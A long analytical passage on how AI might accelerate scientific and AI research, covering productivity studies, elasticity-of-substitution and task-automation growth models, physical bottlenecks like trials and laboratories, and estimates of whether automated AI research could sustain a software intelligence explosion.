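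Laboratory research is different because ideas have to be tested physically. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually takes specialised software. For each of five target molecules, laboratory tests showed signs that some designs attached, although specialised models had helped to produce and select them. UA.News (2026) put the success rate at about 11%. Nobody could tell which designs would work without making and testing them, though 11% may be an excellent rate for protein design. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a useful drug.

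Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows how hard it can be to tell what AI contributed. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Together the agents worked about 20,000 hours, as many as one person works in ten years. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that nobody yet knew what the system did.

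Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the agents' discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, Anthropic's model. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. If the Copenhagen team made the discovery first, the agents' ten years of work mostly duplicated it.

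AI can also change which experiments people choose to do. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hill and Stein (2026), who found that after AlphaFold 2 came out, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. A count of predicted structures would not include that benefit.

### More papers and more code

Famous discoveries show what AI can do at its best, but growth depends on what it adds to ordinary research. This is easiest to measure in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the firm later undid no larger a share of them than before, which is some evidence that quality held up. But developers could also have met the target by splitting their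 work into smaller changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Writing code is only one step in turning an idea into a program that people want, and the other steps evidently didn't speed up as much. An estimate of AI research effort based on the amount of code written would have been several times too high.

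Studies of scientific papers have a similar problem, and it is also harder to tell who uses AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews several of these studies. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI in the text of 2.1 million papers from three online archives. Researchers who appeared to have adopted AI produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. The gains were especially large for some researchers who find it hard to write in English, so part of the increase probably comes from faster writing rather than faster research.

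Renault and colleagues (2026) object that the method identifies adopters by their first paper that looks AI-written. Authors whose output is already rising are more likely to have such a paper, so AI would seem to have made them more productive even if it had no effect. Another study in the same review found smaller gains, of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but it also inferred AI use from the text.

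Hao and colleagues (2026), whom Bazzichi and colleagues cite, report a much larger gap in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference isn't an estimate of AI's effect. The narrowing is small, but we would expect it if similar tools, trained on the same data, drew scientists to the same questions.

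In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student there. The study reported that an AI tool had led scientists at a large company to discover 44% more new materials. It had seemed to provide much better evidence because the company had supposedly given the tool to randomly chosen teams at different times, so the result would not depend on which teams chose to adopt AI. The result is not usable evidence, though some older articles still cite it.

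All these studies examined weaker systems than those of late 2026. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much AI could raise research output in different fields. Widespread use of current AI could double output in some fields. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. By these estimates, computer science could exceed the tenfold speed-up that a century of growth in a decade implies, but chemistry and biology would fall well short of it.

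## What limits research when thinking is abundant?

The calculations so far treated research effort as if it were all thinking. Researchers also need laboratories, instruments, materials and time, and an AI system in a data centre supplies none of these directly. If extra thinking can make up for a shortage of them fairly easily, the shortage only raises the amount of AI needed for a century of progress in a decade. If it can't, no amount of AI would be enough.

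### Research as a set of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide work into tasks and ask which ones machines can do. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into four stages: finding a question, thinking of an idea, designing a way to try it, and testing it. The first three are mostly thinking. Testing can be too, as when a computer checks a proof, but in most sciences it requires making something, measuring it and often waiting.

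When people still have to do part of the work, that part limits how much research can speed up, an instance of what engineers call Amdahl's law. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the law to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of the schedule, so doing both a hundred times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%. The 5% is only an illustration, and it leaves out data analysis and writing, which AI can also speed up. The share is also much higher in mathematics, where thinking takes nearly all the time.

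*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls essential tasks "weak links" when they limit total output however well the other tasks go. In the paper's simplest example, if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would only equal the output of the remaining task.

Researchers can change the steps in their work, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. A chemist who gets better at predicting which compounds will work can make twenty candidates instead of two hundred. How much research gains from abundant thinking depends on how far thinking can replace experimental work in this way.

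### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will use σ% more thinking per experiment. If σ is 1, the share of its budget that goes to thinking stays the same. If σ is below 1, that share falls as thinking gets cheaper, and the scarcity of experiments increasingly limits research. If σ is above 1, the laboratory could eventually do research with almost no experiments.

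The standard equation for combining two inputs in this way is:

S = [s × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

S is research effort, C is thinking and P is everything physical, all measured so that today's level is 1. The share of research spending that now goes to thinking is s.

When σ is below 1, the exponent on C is negative, so more thinking makes the first term smaller. With unlimited thinking that term disappears. If physical inputs stay at today's level, this leaves:

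highest S = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For s, the usual starting point is the share of R&D spending that goes on labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse take 70% from US data. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses about two thirds. (He and Charles Jones are different economists.)

With s at 0.7 and σ at 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise research effort by a factor of only 1/0.3, or 3.3. Ten times as much thinking would achieve most of that gain, raising effort by a factor of 2.7. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a project in which thinking takes 70% of the time.

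If σ is 1, the equation becomes S = C^0.7 × P^0.3, which has no upper limit. A century of progress in a decade takes a constant 254-fold research effort, so thinking alone would have to rise 254^(1/0.7)-fold, or about 2,700-fold. If thinking built up steadily instead, it would have to grow 3.1-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold when physical inputs don't matter. Even the cautious estimate for growth in AI research effort, fivefold a year, is well above 3.1-fold.

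The table shows how much these two cases differ. The last column again uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

| σ | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research effort | Years of ordinary progress in ten years at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 123 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 51,000 | 231 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Unlimited thinking produces a century of growth in a decade only if σ is above about 0.82. Raising σ from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the result from 41 years of growth to 231, so a fairly small disagreement about substitution matters more than a thousandfold disagreement about the number of AI systems.

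MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits with the σ = 1 equation. They conclude that instead of rising 1,000-fold over the decade, thinking might have to rise 10,000-fold, which is still far less than they expect AI to supply. Their arithmetic is reasonable, but in that equation enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

The threshold of 0.82 also depends on other assumptions. Duplication hardly affects it, since the threshold is 0.80 if λ is 1 and 0.85 if λ is 0.5. Thinking's share, s, matters more. The threshold rises to 0.89 if s is 50% and falls to 0.71 if s is 90%. The true share is probably below 70%, because wages also pay technicians to run experiments, though MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI might also replace some non-wage spending.

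The assumption that matters most is that physical inputs don't grow. At any σ below 1, doubling them doubles the limit. If thinking were almost free, laboratories could spend their whole existing research budget on physical inputs for experiments, raising them to 1/0.3, or 3.3 times today's level. At σ = 0.5, that raises the limit from 3.3 to 11, enough for about 35 years of progress in ten. The σ needed for a century of progress in that time falls to 0.78.

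### What is σ in research?

Nobody has measured σ between thinking and everything else that research needs. The closest estimate comes from *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023), which used US patent applications between 1968 and 2019 as a measure of new ideas and estimated how R&D labour and R&D capital combine to produce them. In the two versions of the model that fit the data best, σ was 0.79 and 0.76. With physical inputs fixed and s at 0.7, those values would allow roughly 60 to 80 years of progress in a decade. Both margins of error include 0.82.

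The estimate is less certain than its margins of error suggest. Versions of the model that fit the data less well give values of σ from 0.74 to 2.5. The measure of capital adds up all kinds of past R&D investment, so it isn't a count of instruments. By this measure, R&D capital grew 3.4% a year, while the number of researchers grew 2.1%. Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas are not so much getting harder to find as requiring better equipment to find. If they are right, part of the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured comes from a shortage of equipment, and more thinking would only partly relieve that difficulty.

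Other estimates are lower but less directly relevant. Benjamin Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found σ below 1 in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, and about 0.5 in the typical field. But the study compared teams with different members, so it measures how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on how machines and workers combine in the economy as a whole. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for people and computer chips in AI companies at either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how they set up the equation.

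Benjamin Jones also sees strong evidence of a low σ in history. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him his whole life, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything close to that factor. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the effect of speeding up a task also depends on the task's share of research costs. Suppose σ were 1 and calculation made up 3% of those costs. A hundred-billion-fold improvement in calculation would then only about double research effort, and nobody would have noticed an explosion. If the share were 10%, effort would have risen more than twelvefold, which would be hard to miss. So the argument works only for tasks that used to take up a lot of researchers' time.

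*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a cheaper way to gather evidence at AI companies, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Laboratories in other fields could ask the same question with experiments in place of computing power. But doubling is too small a change to be informative. If thinking makes up 70% of costs, doubling it raises research effort by 54% when σ is 0.5 and by 62% when σ is 1, and no manager can judge that difference. A tenfold increase multiplies effort by 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and by 5 when σ is 1, so the question should be about a tenfold change.

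### Automating research one task at a time

In the equation with two inputs, thinking is a single block that AI takes over all at once. Aghion, Jones and Jones instead model a long list of research tasks that machines take over gradually. They assume σ between tasks is below 1. If it were above 1, accumulating ordinary machines would produce explosive growth in their model even without further automation, and no such growth has occurred.

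If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, the remaining tasks still need people, so the number of researchers limits progress again once machines are plentiful. As long as β is above 0, this one-off automation has only a level effect, meaning that it doesn't permanently raise the growth rate.

If automation continues, the result changes. Let machines take over a fixed percentage, a, of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of researchers then crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, so each task gets more of them. In the notation used here, with duplication added, technology settles at a steady growth rate of:

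g = λ × (n + a/(1 − σ)) / β

Without automation, this reduces to the earlier formula, which gives technology growth of 1.25% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. With σ at 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as another 4% growth in researchers, doubling technology growth to 2.5%. Sustaining ten times the old rate would require automating 18% of the remaining tasks each year, leaving people with about a sixth of today's tasks after ten years. The formula holds only while machines for the automated tasks are plentiful. That seems likely for thinking, given how fast AI is getting cheaper, but much less likely for laboratory work.

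Growth in this model is steady even though machines eventually do almost everything, because the last few tasks always need people. If machines take over every task, human labor no longer limits research. More technology then raises output, which buys more machines, which find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then accelerate until technology becomes infinite at a finite date.

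Complete automation of research isn't sufficient for this, however. In their main example, where people still produce all the goods, β also has to be below 1. If capital contributes 30% of production, the threshold is about 1.4. The central estimate of 2.4 is well above both, while the estimate of about 1 that follows from Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability is near enough to leave the matter open. Aghion and colleagues raise this objection themselves. An AI system might cope with far more existing knowledge than any person can, they write, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". (The condition disappears if machines also produce all the goods.)

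They also describe a problem with incentives. If machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second, faster machines shorten the time before the next invention replaces the last one. In the extreme case, nobody profits from doing the human step, and innovation stops. Governments could pay for that step, so this looks more like a policy problem than a limit on research.

### How many tasks would AI have to take over?

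Benjamin Jones uses a similar model, in which a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines (everything from AI to microscopes) and moves money towards whatever is limiting its research. Jones assumes that σ is 0.5, that machines now do half of all research tasks, and that they account for a third of spending.

If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI made up half of the machines and only AI improved this much, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If machines took over all human tasks at their present productivity, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast. Large gains require machines to do more tasks and do them much better.

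The next table shows the maximum speedup in progress if machines took over part of the work human researchers now do and were infinitely productive at it.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 56 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones's benchmark for transformative AI is a tenfold speed-up, which isn't possible until machines take over slightly more than half of the research tasks humans do now. If they take over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. The share of tasks machines take over therefore matters more than how well they do any one of them. A data centre full of geniuses wouldn't achieve a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside it.

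A century of growth in a decade requires more than a tenfold speed-up today. In Jones's model, raising research effort 254-fold would take automating about 91% of human tasks. The figure would be 99.6% if people had to do a fixed share of the work. It is lower in Jones's model because tasks can partly replace one another and money moves to the scarce ones.

But the table generously assumes that microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings become infinitely productive along with AI. Suppose instead that half of today's spending on machines, or a sixth of all research spending, goes to things AI can't improve. Then even if AI did every human task perfectly and for free, research effort could rise at most 36-fold. That would produce about 56 years of progress in a decade.

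Automation may also create new work for people. In a comment that Jones cites, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important research. Someone has to work out how to use new instruments, which also lead to new questions.

### Trials, instruments and waiting

Medicine has some of the clearest limits. A new drug typically takes about eight years to get from its first test in people to approval. Even if AI designed a perfect drug on the first day of the fast decade, patients would not get it until near the end, and what doctors learned from using it would come too late to produce a second generation before the decade ended.

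Much of those eight years is avoidable delay. Companies wait for funding, recruit patients slowly and prepare long applications. US regulators held the key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have been one reason. More effective drugs would also need smaller trials, because a trial can detect an effect twice as large with about a quarter as many patients. Amodei similarly argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and he points to the Covid vaccines, which worked very well and reached patients in under a year.

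Some of the time it takes to test a drug doesn't depend on how good the drug is. A trial of whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. Doctors have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. More thinking can improve the choice of drug and the design of the trial, but enough patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show its effects.

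Large instruments are also slow to build. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took about ten years to construct. If physicists need results from each accelerator to decide what to build next, they could build only one in a decade at that pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thinking would change how researchers use scarce equipment. It would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Researchers could also reanalyse old data, and simulations could replace many experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics.

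AI can already rank molecules or materials before anyone pays to test them. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies of drug companies that found AI helped most with moderately novel drugs and at firms with enough expertise to weed out false positives. The finding about novelty makes sense because a model predicts best what resembles the data it learned from.

Better selection also has a limit. About 11% of the proteins that OpenAI's models designed attached to their targets. If the models learned to predict perfectly which designs would succeed, a laboratory could get the same number of successes from about a ninth as many tests. Beyond that point, more successes would require more tests. AI could still find better targets, so this ninefold gain isn't a limit on what protein research could achieve.

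AlphaFold, the best example of prediction replacing experiments, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. A field without a similar archive has to build one before AI can do the same there.

### Building more laboratories

The other reply is to expand the physical side of research. AI could first direct people to run many more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over. A robotic laboratory running day and night would use each bench for about four times as many hours as one running 40 hours a week. At σ = 0.5, this would raise the limit on research effort from 3.3 to 14, enough for about 38 years of progress in a decade. Running day and night would help less where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

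Even with unlimited thinking, a century of growth in a decade would require physical inputs at 76 times today's level throughout the decade if σ is 0.5. R&D spending is around 3% of economic output, and about 30% of that spending goes to physical inputs. At today's prices, 76 times as much would cost nearly 70% of current output. Robots would therefore have to make laboratories far cheaper before such a decade could begin, or σ would have to be higher than 0.5.

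MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to become cheap. In one of their examples, automated factories build more automated factories and double in number about every two and a half years. If laboratories multiplied at the same pace from today's level and thinking were unlimited, research would make about 42 years of progress in the first ten years. Progress would be much faster in the following decade, because it would begin with 16 times as many laboratories as today.

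### Fields that need no laboratory

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the world could see a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, because average progress across fields is what matters. Faster progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could make up the difference.

This argument is strong for progress in their broad sense, which includes theorems, but much weaker for TFP. Suppose that fields without laboratories produce a fifth of TFP growth and the other fields continue at their old pace. For total TFP to grow ten times as fast, the fields without laboratories would have to advance 46 times as fast, and keep doing so as new ideas in them became harder to find.

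Theory can help the slower fields too. A better battery simulation, for example, reduces the number of batteries engineers have to build. But σ already measures how well thinking replaces experiments, so treating this benefit as a separate reason for optimism would count it twice.

### Finding ways around obstacles

Amodei accepts that many things besides intelligence limit progress. In the essay that introduced the compressed century, he asked economists to study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps when other things are scarce. He thought these other limits would be severe at first, but that greater intelligence would make it possible to get around most of them over time, and that only the laws of physics were absolute. For example, scientists might learn to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, or help to redesign the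 clinical trial system.

In the models' terms, σ is higher over long periods than over short ones. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, machines and workers replace each other more easily when the set of automated tasks can change than when it is fixed. Estimates from a few decades of ordinary research might therefore understate what AI could do, because human researchers have never had enough thinking time to redesign every experiment.

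In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, a superintelligent AI system keeps finding better ways to do physical tasks, and growth explodes. In another, there is a fixed limit to how well physical tasks can be done, and growth may nearly stop once thinking tasks can't be improved any further. They point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, partly because thermodynamics limits how much work a heat engine can get from its fuel.

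Amodei's argument seems right to me for most obstacles over a century, but it is much less certain over ten years, because finding a way around an obstacle is itself research and may need its own experiments. Suppose AI devises a blood test that predicts within a month whether a drug will prevent heart attacks. Regulators would want evidence that it works. If stored blood from old trials can provide that evidence, the test might save years on every later drug. If not, somebody has to run another five-year trial to check the test.

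## Can AI research on AI sustain its own acceleration?

Research on AI software avoids many of the delays that slow medicine and physics. An AI system can write a new training method, test it and read the results inside a data centre, and a better method can produce better AI researchers. In this software feedback loop, AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. If each round of improvement arrived sooner than the last, AI research effort could grow much faster than recent trends in prices and chips suggest. Current estimates put the loop close to the point where successive rounds would speed up, but with wide margins of error on both sides.

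*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates three ideas that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself. This is common, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers, for example. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stopped growing. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, means that AI's capabilities become infinite at a finite date.

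The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not follow, because ideas also get harder to find, so each generation of AI could be better at research than the last and still take longer to produce its successor.

### The condition for acceleration

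The idea production function can describe this loop. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many equally good AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. If AI does all the research on AI, research effort S is proportional to A. The usual equation was:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Replacing S with a multiple of A gives:

growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Better software speeds up growth by supplying more researchers (the λ in the exponent), but slows it by using up the easier ideas (the β). Progress therefore accelerates if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1.

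In the earlier steady state, technology grew λ/β times as fast as research effort. So r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The loop accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run.

For the US economy as a whole, λ/β is about 0.3 to 0.4, or about 1 with Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 5. A loop would fade quickly at 0.3 to 0.4 and be explosive at 5, so whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on the ratio for software research.

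Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A stock of chips runs one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

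| Papers needed for successive doublings | r | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 0.6 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the last row, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall to zero.

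Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose software takes a month to double the first time. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 32-fold in ten months. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the third takes 12, and the level of software in the model reaches infinity after 81 days.

### Estimating the return to research

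Nobody has observed AI research without people in it, but r also describes research by people, so economists estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared that with growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

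Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources), 1.6 for how much AI learns from a given amount of trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms of all kinds, the typical efficiency gain was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That implies an r of around 4, although counts of graduates are a very rough measure of research effort.

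Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Most cover only the main stage of training, so they leave out gains from later fine-tuning and from teaching models to use tools. They also leave out new abilities. Each omission might justify raising r by up to a factor of two, which brings the best guess to between 1 and 4. But the stock of chips was growing quickly during this progress, and some of the improvements may have depended on that growth. To estimate r with chips held fixed, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

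That range includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes. The adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to change which outcome the estimate implies.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though two of the three margins of error include 1. Chan and colleagues point out that most such estimates measure how efficiently developers train AI, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the AI runs. Nobody knows whether research improves both equally.

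They also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging the estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, if AI took over all the research, each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If software now doubles every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means researchers make each other more productive instead of duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace in two and a half years. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how soon it does.

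### How big would the burst be?

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. In its model, research needs both thinking and chips for experiments. The number of chips is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips is 1, so more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less efficiently.

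The result depends mainly on three quantities that no one has measured well. The first is how much software progress speeds up at the moment of full automation, which the paper assumes is a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The second is r, which the paper puts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 after allowing for the fixed number of chips. The third is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits. The paper assumes a gain between a million-fold and ten-thousand-trillion-fold, with r falling steadily to zero along the way.

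| Years of AI progress at the recent rate | Chance that they happen within one year | Chance that they happen within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of AI progress here means the progress that better software and more computing have together produced in a recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements at the recent rate. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which could barely produce coherent text, from the first ChatGPT.

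Much of this burst doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. If full automation made software progress eight times as fast and it stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years' worth of software progress, or four years' worth of AI progress. The first row of the table therefore depends heavily on the initial jump, while the second depends more on r staying above 1 for a long time. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

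The time needed to train each new system could also slow the loop. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a better training method doesn't produce better AI researchers until developers have trained a system with it. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing.

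*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that AI research improves AI in discrete steps, whereas the usual equations treat improvement as continuous. If every step takes at least some minimum time, even a day, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and each adds a finite improvement. AI can therefore never become infinitely capable at a finite date, however large the improvements are. It could still improve faster than exponentially, so a self-sustaining acceleration doesn't have to be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Ord also notes that these models describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in how intelligent each system is. Since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, Ord thinks the models may understate what is possible.

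### Capability and efficiency

Using a single measure of software implies that enough mediocre researchers are equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

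Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion, Jones and Jones did for research in general. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it can do on them with a given amount of computing. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and the number of people and chips stays fixed.

If AI's efficiency keeps rising but its capability doesn't, it does its own tasks faster and faster while people still have to do the rest. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only to about six times what people would achieve alone.

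If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more tasks, but the same chips still supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Even when AI can do nearly everything, total research effort can't exceed the combined work of people and that fixed AI workforce. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

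efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

In the long run, the smaller of the two determines the pace. The first formula is r, applied to the cost of running AI. The second includes σ because the remaining human tasks slow research less if other work can partly replace them.

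#### Efficiency

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. His figure for efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, is a weighted average of four estimates. With continuous compounding, these are growth rates of 0.86 and 0.92, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The table shows the return each estimate would give on its own.

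| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Weight | Efficiency return on this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a given score on a science test, without the effect of cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a given level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image recognition system to a given level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
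| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The figure in the top row is the closest to what the model needs, but it comes from a few AI models over less than two years. It is also far below the 13-fold yearly fall in prices that Roodman and Bye found. Raw prices also reflect cheaper chips, changes in profit margins, and large training runs that companies use to improve small models. None of these would be guaranteed in a loop with a fixed stock of chips.

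The estimate depends just as much on how research effort is measured. If effort includes chips for experiments, it grows faster and the efficiency return falls to 0.8. If it includes research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers have grown by only about 23% a year, the return rises above 4. Counting only a company's own staff seems a reasonable middle choice, but companies also benefit from ideas that other people publish, and a return of 1.07 is so close to 1 that a small error could put the true value below it.

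#### Capability

There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

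How much a longer horizon increases the share of tasks AI can do depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli fits a curve to the tasks that people completed in METR's tests. On that curve, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remains for people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to more computing, and arrives at a capability return of 3.45.

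Doubling cumulative research cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. The maximum amount of research that people and unlimited AI labour could do together then rises about 11-fold, far more than is needed to sustain the loop.

This estimate is based on little data too. Only 15 of the tasks that people completed took them longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If the curve starts at one hour instead of four, the capability return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

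#### Forty-nine per cent

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 95% of them the efficiency return fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability return fell between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
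| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, which used ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli says this share isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. A more dependable finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

Efficiency growth is also the main source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Knowing its true rate would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

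Two features of the model make it too pessimistic if AI becomes very good at research. People always keep some of the tasks, so the model can't describe full automation. And an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient, even if no number of people could match it. The model is too optimistic in assuming that all chips run AI researchers and none run experiments.

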